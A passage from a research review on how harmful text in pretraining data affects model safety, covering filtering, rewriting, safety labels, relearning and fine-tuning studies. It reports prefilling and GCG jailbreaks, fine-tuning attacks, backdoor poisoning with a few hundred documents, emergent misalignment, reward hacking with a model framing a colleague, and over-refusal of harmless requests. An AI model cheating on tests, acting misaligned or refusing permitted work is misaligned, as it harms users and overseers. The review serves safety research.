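| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% |

The model trained only on safe documents did worst, which advocates of exposure can cite as evidence. Maini and colleagues suggest that it never saw unsafe patterns and so didn't learn how to respond to them. That overstates the case, because every model saw harmful requests and refusals in post-training. Keeping only documents with a score of 0 also removes a lot of mildly sensitive text about history, medicine and crime, and losing that text may have mattered more than losing the worst material.

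Only the comparison between the table's top two rows involves harmful text in its original form, and those rows differ by five percentage points. The treated data lowered the rate a further 21 points below the safe-only model's, which supports explaining harmful text much more strongly than it supports leaving it as it is.

### What rewriting keeps and what it loses

*Generative Data Refinement* gives some idea of how much information survives rewriting. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrote 100,000 pairs of 4chan posts and replies, lowering their average toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13. The rewritten posts were as varied as the originals, whereas conversations that the same model invented from scratch shared about three times as much wording with one another.

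The researchers also had the model extract facts from the posts and turn them into quiz questions. A smaller model fine-tuned on the cleaned posts answered 92% of a sample of 5,000 questions correctly, more than before this training. The test probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers used a single prompt to have the model both clean the posts and pick out the facts. It also involved fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Cleaning the data can take up to about a third as much computing as training on it, though developers can reuse the cleaned text.

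Rewriting of this kind keeps the forum users' knowledge but removes their behaviour. That suits a developer who wants the facts, but a model can't learn what contempt looks like from posts that contain none. The rewrites in Safety Pretraining retain more information about the harm because they describe what was wrong with the original. The 4chan study did not test whether a model trained on the cleaned posts could still recognise abuse or was easier to steer.

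### When to start

Maini's team used treated data from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, tested later starts in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One model received rewritten text, refusals and tagged text from the beginning. Two others trained only on safe documents for the first 20% and 60% of the tokens, respectively, before receiving the treated text, and another never received it.

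With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained on safe documents throughout was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, the model that started at 20% did best. With SafeBeam, the model trained with tags from the beginning was the safest on most tests, although those that started later resisted GCG attacks better. Starting early did not reduce general ability. The model that started immediately averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for the one that never started.

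Sam's team also fitted linear probes to tell safe from harmful web pages. The earlier the treated text appeared, the more cleanly the probes separated the two groups. The effect was slight without tags and much clearer with them. This is some of the best evidence that pretraining data can give harm a distinct internal representation, but the tags account for most of the effect, and a developer who adds unmarked abuse doesn't provide them.

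None of these runs added raw harmful text, so the safe-only model's result shows that treated text is better than none, but not whether raw text would be too. The amount of treated text also varied with the timing, because the mixture containing it ran for 600, 480, 240 or 0 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues reply that more treated text did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But if an intermediate amount works best, the same pattern would appear whatever the timing.

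In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of harmful text constant. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, of which 5.5% came from documents that a classifier rated harmful. They kept these documents and inserted into each a comment on the text up to that point. The comments averaged 53 tokens, were written in the first person and referred to a written constitution of values. They also added comments to an equal amount of harmless text, so that the commenting voice would not appear only alongside harmful text.

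One model saw the comments throughout pretraining. Another saw the same comments only in the final stage, when the team showed it the documents again but trained it to predict only the comments. The two models thus learned to predict the same tokens at different times. Two baselines had no comments, and for one the team excluded the harmful documents from the training objective.

Early comments were better for values. The model trained on them throughout followed the constitution more closely and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike any in its training, while late comments had little effect on either measure. The early model's advantage on risky choices grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, to 19 points in the larger one. Late comments were at least as good as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks, and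 both beat the baselines.

This helps explain Sam's mixed results. Refusing harmful requests seems to depend on fairly recent training, while separating safe from harmful text cleanly inside the model, or forming a stable set of priorities, seems to require training that starts early. Adding comments also lets a developer keep raw harmful text without leaving it unexplained. But the models with comments were trained on both the harmful documents and the comments, while the filtered baseline was trained on neither, so their better results do not show that the documents themselves helped.

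### Verdicts after the text

In conditional training, the label comes before the text, so the model learns to write text that fits the label. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) put the label after the text, so that the model learns to judge what it has just written. They call this method Safety Reflection Pretraining. (They are a different team from the one that trained OLMo-1B on 4chan posts.)

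The team divided 100 billion tokens of educational web pages into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labelled each passage "safe", or "unsafe" with a category such as violence, and the team inserted the label directly after the passage. With each "unsafe" label, they included a marker that ends the text, to teach the model to stop there. They used the same format in post-training, so the finished assistant keeps labelling its answer as it writes.

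The table shows how often, in per cent, a judge found that models with 1.7 billion parameters complied with harmful requests. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The other two columns show results for the GCG attack on different sets of requests.

| Verdicts added in | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
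|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| Post-training only | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Both stages | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Adding verdicts in pretraining alone either did not help or made things worse. Post-training provided most of the protection, though pretraining on verdicts removed two to four fifths of the successful attacks that remained. Minder and colleagues similarly found that their comments helped less when post-training did not use the same voice. A developer who labels a corpus therefore has to plan the later stages of training around the labels.

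The verdicts also helped models recognise unsafe responses. The model trained on them in both pretraining and post-training identified 91% of unsafe responses, but raised slightly more false alarms than the model that saw them only in post-training, which identified 80%. However, models that saw verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size in tests of up to 4 billion parameters. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models might need verdicts in only the later part of pretraining.

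Rewriting did worse in their comparison with SafeLM than in Maini's own tests. SafeLM followed instructions much less accurately than their ordinary baseline, which they attribute to its frequent refusals of harmless requests. Maini's team had found no such problem on a different set of harmless prompts.

Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and their effects to study why rewriting might fail. They counted a statement that a drug causes heart failure as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but counted an answer naming a drug that causes heart failure as unsafe, because a poisoner could use it. They trained small models on several versions of this data and attacked them by prefilling their answers and by fine-tuning them on harmless questions.

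Removing the unsafe statements still left attack success rates of 31% and 43%, because the models could infer them from the safe ones. Rewriting the unsafe statements as warnings left rates of 43% and 62%, probably because a warning still names the drug. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. Filtering out the unsafe statements and adding verdicts brought the rates down to 8% and 2%, with accuracy at 75%. When the knowledge itself is dangerous, explaining why something is harmful can also teach the model the dangerous fact.

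The verdicts offer little protection once other people have the model's weights. In the main fine-tuning tests, the company controls the process, mixes a few of its own safety examples into the customer's data and prompts the model to begin with a verdict. Without those measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 21% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 80% after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

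### A separate channel for control

All these labels are in the same token stream as the user's text, so a user can write text that counteracts them. Castillo and colleagues designed Mancelle-3B to remove this weakness. Its encoder processes a list of properties that the next passage should or should not have. Its decoder generates the text and can use the encoder's output, but no information flows from the text to the encoder.

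The list replaces a single good-or-bad label with 844 properties. To obtain them, the team ran an existing model over the training text and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They then discarded poor features and merged similar ones. They also spliced the training passages so that each was harder to predict from the text before it, which made the control channel more useful for prediction. If the operator sets no properties, the model predicts those of its next passage itself.

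The team steered the model towards a concept, then had another language model write additions to the prompt meant to remove the concept from the reply. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original concept score. Two stronger models of similar size, given the concept as an instruction in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%. An older model trained specifically to follow such instructions kept 85%, so post-training can provide much of this resistance. But a more persistent attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, defeated 21 of 47 concepts in the older model and only 2 of 37 in Mancelle-3B.

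The fairest comparison is between two models with about 400 million parameters, trained on the same data with and without the channel. After the attacks through the prompt, the model with the channel still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for the concept on a scale from 0 to 2, while the model without it scored at most 0.83. An attacker who can change the model's internal activations can weaken the channel about as much as ordinary steering, so the channel does not safeguard models whose weights are published. Labelling enough text to train such a model without repeating any would also take about half as much computing as the pretraining itself. The team labelled 54 billion tokens and repeated them almost ten times, which they think explains the model's slightly lower scores on general benchmarks.

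These tests measured how well the models kept a concept in their replies, whereas a developer worried about abuse needs to keep a concept out, perhaps when a user is trying to introduce it. Mancelle-3B is not a good model for testing whether the channel could keep abuse out, because it learned from educational web pages, which probably contain little abuse.

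## Pretraining experiments that remove harmful text

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, object to conditional training because the model still learns the harmful knowledge, which a clever prompt may draw out. Filtering comes closest to preventing a model from learning harmful material when that material is technical knowledge, and the experiments on such knowledge are the strongest evidence for leaving harmful text out.

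### Filtering out the biology of weapons

O'Brien and colleagues tried to train models with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless but cover neighbouring subjects, such as genetically engineering viruses, so a model that fails the test probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

Their filter had two stages. For the first, they used a language model to pick out technical terms from about 15,000 papers on these subjects, and kept 6,178 distinctive ones. Any document with at least two of the terms went to the second stage, where a small classifier decided whether to remove it. More than 90% of the documents never reached the classifier, so the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

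The first stage is a word list, the kind of filter that Dodge and colleagues advised against. On a test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but, as is usual with word lists, much of what it flagged was irrelevant (more than half). The team used the list alone for the "strong" filter, which removed 8.4% of documents in pretraining and 9.4% in midtraining. The "weak" filter was the same in pretraining, but in midtraining the classifier reduced the share removed to 5.0%.

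The table gives scores in per cent. Guessing would earn 25% in the first two columns of results.

| Training data | WMDP-Bio, options visible | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests, including MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original exam, so the team also measured the probability each model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. On that test, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options visible, they lost only about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, even though the team had dropped the questions that other models could answer without reading them. Test-taking tricks may account for some of the remaining margin. Two more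 models, with other combinations of the stages, had similar scores, so the result doesn't depend on a single run.

Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it is not much of an improvement.

The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of papers from the collection the exam was based on. All the models improved, but after 10,000 steps the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered one. For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's activations when a forbidden subject appears, to the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on the papers quickly undid the circuit breaking, and so did fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, though the Wikipedia fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

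O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The team had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. A search tool could therefore restore much of the knowledge that filtering removed. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood supplied text and fine-tuning together.

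In a blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a restricted database for trusted users only. The result also suggests that a filtered model could recognise dangerous text if it were used for moderation, though the team did not test this.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool to give it as many documents as the unfiltered one, so a shortage of data can't explain the results. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points that the unfiltered model had scored above chance, which the team reports as a 33% reduction. Performance on general knowledge, science, programming,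 prose and mathematics did not drop significantly, although the mathematics results were noisy.

The effect is modest, partly because the unfiltered model had so little knowledge to begin with. The team chose the filter's threshold after comparing results at several settings, which may slightly inflate the figure. They left tests of resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

They compared several classifiers on artificial documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when Sonnet double-checked the smaller model's decisions on real pretraining documents, the filter stopped working, and a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. To know whether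 a filter works, a developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered data.

Some developers of biological models already rely on such filters. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives). ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

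### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the subject closest to it. Filtering whole documents misses many scattered medical passages, because only about 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens. It also removes non-medical text, because only half of the tokens in the documents their classifier flagged were medical. Scattered passages can teach a model a surprising amount. For example, GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French quotations in English pages.

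To label individual tokens, the researchers found 600 features related to medicine in a sparse autoencoder for an existing large model. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would be marked. Running the large model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to predict the labels.

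The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, which replaced medical tokens in the training text with placeholders, the largest model predicted medical articles no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both filters were more effective on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and token filtering only slightly reduced their performance in biology. When a user asked how adults get botulism, one token-filtered model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

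Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training rather than at the start.

### How quickly a model can relearn

A model that is far behind in medicine can still catch up with little fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with placeholders needed 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. The model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. All these amounts were less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens, and that share shrank as the models grew.

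Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, looked for the reason in skills that are easier to measure. In one experiment they trained models on chess games in which no check occurs, so the models never saw a player respond to a direct threat to the king. They then showed the models the first check in other games. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the player's actual move highest in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. A related model, which read replies to check but was never trained to predict them, put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. The models had learned from the rest of the corpus how to judge replies to check, and mainly lacked the rule that a player in check must respond to it.

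When the team restored the training signal for replies to check, chess models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needs, or 3% to 8% counting the steps for restarting the optimiser. Learning an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the real one, so a general readiness to learn can't fully explain why the models needed so little.

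Marosi and Antal found the same thing with a programming language. They cut documents about Rust to 3% of their natural share in the training data of a seven-billion-parameter model, which then predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model. When retrained on Rust, the filtered model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the text the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In their experiments, relearning also took less training as a model improved at everything else, and they conclude that filtering only delays a capability. They note that the fine-tuning attack in the weapons study used only 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining, whereas they retrained their Rust model on up to 13%.

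Filtering a skill out of the training data still lasts longer than erasing it afterwards. Chess models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it.

A developer may be able to make filtering more effective by using the removed text during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment with document filtering, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which adjusts the weights to make those documents less predictable. They then measured how much fine-tuning each model with about one billion parameters needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical articles.

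| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 2.09 million |

The advantage over document filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. The error on ordinary text hardly changed, and performance on biology fell less than with token filtering. On medical exam questions, though, the advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. Two million tokens is also only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens.

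These amounts are far below the 300 million tokens in the weapons study, probably because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical articles as soon as it picks up their style and vocabulary, but it needs particular facts to answer exam questions.

Training on unwanted text with gradient ascent does improve control, in that it makes the model more resistant to later fine-tuning. This does not support upsampling, however, because gradient ascent makes the model less likely to produce the text that upsampling would teach it to write.

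### Refusing what the model has never seen

Rathi and Radford tested whether it is harder to teach a model to refuse questions on a topic it knows little about. They fine-tuned their largest models, which had already had chat training, to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer everyday requests normally. They then asked new questions of both kinds, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

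The model that had seen placeholders instead of medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of everyday requests. But the model that had read medical tokens without learning to predict them refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Document filtering worked worst, because the resulting model refused everyday requests almost as often as medical questions. Refusals spilled over less to everyday requests when the team trained the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence.

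Rathi and Radford think that refusal is easy to learn when unfamiliarity is a reliable signal, because the model only has to distinguish the kind of text it has trained on from the kind it hasn't. This could also explain why the filters differ. Placeholders make medical language almost entirely new to the model. That language is less unfamiliar if the model has read medical text as context throughout pretraining. Document filtering leaves medical passages in pages about other subjects, which makes the two kinds of text harder to tell apart. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

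A linear probe could tell medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller in larger models. But when Rathi and Radford fitted probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers, the probes were much less accurate in the token-filtered models. A model that has learned about neither subject has little basis for separating them. That test used models with only 61 million parameters, so this difference might also shrink in larger models.

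Unfamiliarity can therefore help a model refuse a whole subject, but it doesn't reliably help the model distinguish between requests within that subject. Suppose a developer wants a model to explain how vaccines work but refuse to help someone modify a virus. If the filter has removed all of virology, the model may be unable to tell the two requests apart. The argument for exposure is much stronger in this case, because the developer would have to either build a filter precise enough to remove only the dangerous part or keep the subject in and teach the distinction in post-training.

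### Knowledge and conduct

Filtering can't make all harmful text unfamiliar to a model, and where it can't, unfamiliarity offers no protection. As Rathi and Radford point out, a model pretrained without toxic text has still seen the same words in other contexts. For example, every word of "go back where you came from" appears in travel writing and family letters. Deception is even harder to remove, because it draws on abilities that developers want. To follow a detective novel, a model has to keep track of what one character knows and another doesn't, and lying requires the same skill.

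This is a reason to expect filtering to fail for conduct even where it works for facts, as O'Brien and colleagues suspected. They also attacked models from the Safety Pretraining study by Maini and colleagues, whose filter targeted harmful text in general. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and they were vulnerable to prompts containing a few examples of the unwanted behaviour. The models that Sam and colleagues trained only on safe text also did badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Tice and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well because they found a benefit from filtering out text about AI, although it mostly disappeared after post-training.

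Knowledge and conduct aren't sharply separate. The chess models learned most of a skill from games that never showed it, and dangerous expertise includes skills such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed. A filter may remove the facts and leave the ability to use them, as the test with abstracts in the prompt suggests. Misconduct can also depend on facts, and Chen and colleagues also suggest filtering out research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage.

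### Who and what else a filter removes

Filters for harmful text also tend to remove text about the people it targets, because a news report about abuse uses many of the same words as the abuse itself. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models to identify the filters that developers use, then tested how those filters affect groups vulnerable to discrimination. The filters reduced harmful content but also made these groups more under-represented in the data.

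Removing abuse can still make a model less prejudiced. In the study that balanced a small corpus by gender, Trhlik and colleagues also removed every sentence that a classifier rated toxic or hateful, about 3.4% of the total. The resulting model preferred stereotyped sentences much less often, though its language ability fell slightly. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences caused the same loss of ability without the same fall in bias, so most of the fall in bias came from removing abuse, and the loss of ability came from having less text.

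They also tried having a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences. Language ability improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewrites carried over the larger model's biases.

The two studies are compatible, because one counts who appears in the data and the other measures how much a model stereotypes them. A filter could reduce both what a model learns about a group and how much it stereotypes that group. However, the second study trained its models on only about 100 million words and did not test whether they had become worse at recognising abuse.

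Outsiders can rarely check for such effects. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the leading developers that mention filtering gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it measured success. Filtering can also be used for censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment techniques, points out that keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events, while classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Filtering a public dataset in this way also affects models trained on it by other developers, who may not know that anything is missing.

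## Fine-tuning and poisoning studies: how far a few bad examples spread

Fine-tuning and poisoning experiments have produced large effects from very small amounts of bad text, and this is the main risk of including it deliberately. A developer therefore can't assume that abuse making up 1% of a corpus will have about 1% of the effect, although that is roughly true of what a base model writes with no prompt.

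### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. In conversations unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This spread from a narrow set of bad examples to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers to 20% of open-ended questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

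Betley's team also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned in their tests, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on what secretly giving such code to an unsuspecting user implies about the assistant.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Steering the original model towards this "toxic persona"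 feature made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes the model more likely to give bad advice, which reduces its error on the fine-tuning examples, but also brings out the character's other habits. Reinforcement learning experiments support this explanation. Training with a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers also caused broad misalignment, even though a score carries too little information to teach a model a whole personality.

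If they are right, bad text in pretraining supplies both the character that later training can bring out and the feature that lets researchers detect and suppress it. Filtering out text about AI is not enough to remove that character. All of Tice's models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice, including those pretrained on a filtered corpus, which had no text about AI but still contained human villains.

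### How much bad data it takes

Wang's team also mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. With 5% bad examples, the models passed the misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active.

Far fewer bad examples are enough to misalign a model when there are no good ones alongside them. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples, or 295, had slightly more effect than using the full set. In Wang's experiment, 300 bad examples among 5,700 good ones had no visible effect. The comparison is rough because the models and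 subjects differ, but it suggests that good examples of the same kind limit the effect of bad ones.

Dubiński and colleagues found that attempts to stop misalignment from spreading may only hide it. They mixed the insecure code with harmless chat and tested the models twice, once with plain questions and once with prompts that resembled the bad examples. In the second test, they asked most of the models to answer as a piece of Python text, but told the model trained on requests with a teaching purpose that the answer was for a class. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

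| Fine-tuning data | Model | Plain questions | Prompts resembling the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | GPT-4o | 20 | 65 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

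With the coding prompt, the model trained on 20% insecure code was almost as misaligned as the one trained on 90%. Even 5% caused some misalignment. In another experiment, the team trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When the poisoned recipes made up 20% of the data, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip.

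Training on harmless chat after the bad code worked much better than mixing the two. The remaining rate of 0.41% is about ten times the rate on plain questions, but still very low. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that mixing unrelated chat with bad medical, financial and sports advice only slightly reduced misalignment on some of these subjects and did not eliminate it.

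Dilution can fail because the share of bad text within a context matters more than its share of the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 1,000 bad ones. If the bad ones open with a common greeting that ten million harmless documents also use, only about 0.01% of the documents with that greeting are bad. But if they open with an odd phrase that appears in just 50 harmless documents, about 95% of the documents with that phrase are bad.

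### A constant number of poisoned documents

An attacker can create a backdoor by planting documents that link a rare trigger to an unwanted behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The same few hundred poisoned documents worked about equally well on all of them, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models' data, fewer than two tokens in a million were poisoned. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

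A low percentage of harmful documents therefore does not by itself make a corpus safe. If a corpus contains a million harmful documents of some kind and a filter removes 99.9% of them, a thousand remain.

But a backdoor is unusually easy to learn. Its trigger appears nowhere else, so no clean document pairs it with different behaviour. The behaviours that Souly and colleagues tested in pretraining were also simple, such as switching to another language. The poisoned documents all follow one rule, unlike the unrelated biographies that a small model failed to learn after thousands of repetitions. Forum abuse has no secret trigger, and in most contexts it competes with a great deal of polite text. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, and the team did not test whether any would survive realistic post-training.

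### Which examples do the damage

If a few hundred examples can matter, a developer would like to know which ones. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence on misalignment with a formula that resembles those of optimal design theory:

influence = −gᵀ H⁻¹ gₘ

Here gₘ describes how the error on example m changes as each weight changes, and g does the same for the model's tendency to give misaligned answers. The matrix H measures how sharply the total training error curves around the final weights. In linear regression, H is proportional to the information matrix. An example has a large influence if it pushes the weights in a direction that affects misalignment and that the rest of the data constrain only weakly.

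The team checked these estimates by removing examples and retraining. Removing a random fifth of the career advice barely changed the misalignment rate of 45%. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, even though all the examples were bad advice.

The influential examples are hard to recognise by reading them. They were more often overconfident and clearly wrong, but choosing examples by those properties had less effect than choosing them by influence. The rankings also varied between models: for career and education advice, scores from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while scores from repeated runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A list of the worst documents for one model may therefore be a poor guide for another.

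Training examples can cause misalignment even when they look harmless. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on eccentric tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Forecasting the overall effect of a dataset is somewhat easier. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They then had AI forecasters predict which failures would increase. Each forecaster's score was how often it rated a case where the failure increased above one where it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

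A more structured method scored 0.80. An AI auditor searches the dataset and reports on its harmful patterns, and a second step rates how strongly the data push towards each failure. A statistical model then combines these ratings with how often each failure usually occurs and how prone the target model already is to it. The most useful signal was the dataset's highest rating across all failures, which fits the idea that a general persona drives the misalignment.

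When the team used the forecasts to remove examples from ordinary chat data, the resulting models did better on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in simulated conversations was too small to distinguish from chance. All the datasets had about 1,000 examples, so the method is untested at the scale of a pretraining corpus.

### From documents about cheating to wider misconduct

The experiments above used demonstrations of bad behaviour, but documents that only describe it can matter too, particularly if later training rewards it. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, a form of reward hacking, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Training on the documents alone had not made it more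 misaligned. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the misalignment disappeared from chat tests, but in some tests where the model acted as an agent, up to 70% of it remained.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They trained the models on about 70,000 such documents, with no other text mixed in. Afterwards, the models mentioned the specific cheats in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0–7%. They still rarely cheated without encouragement, so the documents had mostly taught them about the cheats.

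Both OLMo models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Misconduct beyond cheating was inconsistent. One run of the smaller OLMo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but rates on most other tests were 10% or lower. Unlike Anthropic, the team found that the documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models.

The documents' claims about AI also matter. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports the Anthropic experiment that the AI Futures Project discussed. Documents about Claude cheating raised the rate of reward hacking in the largest model from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents claiming that Claude never does it lowered the rate to 3.5%. Post-training then removed most of the effect.

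In another, less reassuring experiment, the team gave models supervised training that left very little reward-seeking reasoning, then put them in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more, but those trained on the documents about a cheating Claude showed substantially more reward-seeking than the others. Post-training may therefore hide a tendency that a badly designed reward can later bring back.

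### Asking for the behaviour during training

The insecure code for teaching suggests a remedy, because the user's request gave the assistant an innocent reason for writing it. In inoculation prompting, the developer deliberately adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples before fine-tuning, then leaves it out when the model is in use. This is a fine-tuning counterpart of conditional training.

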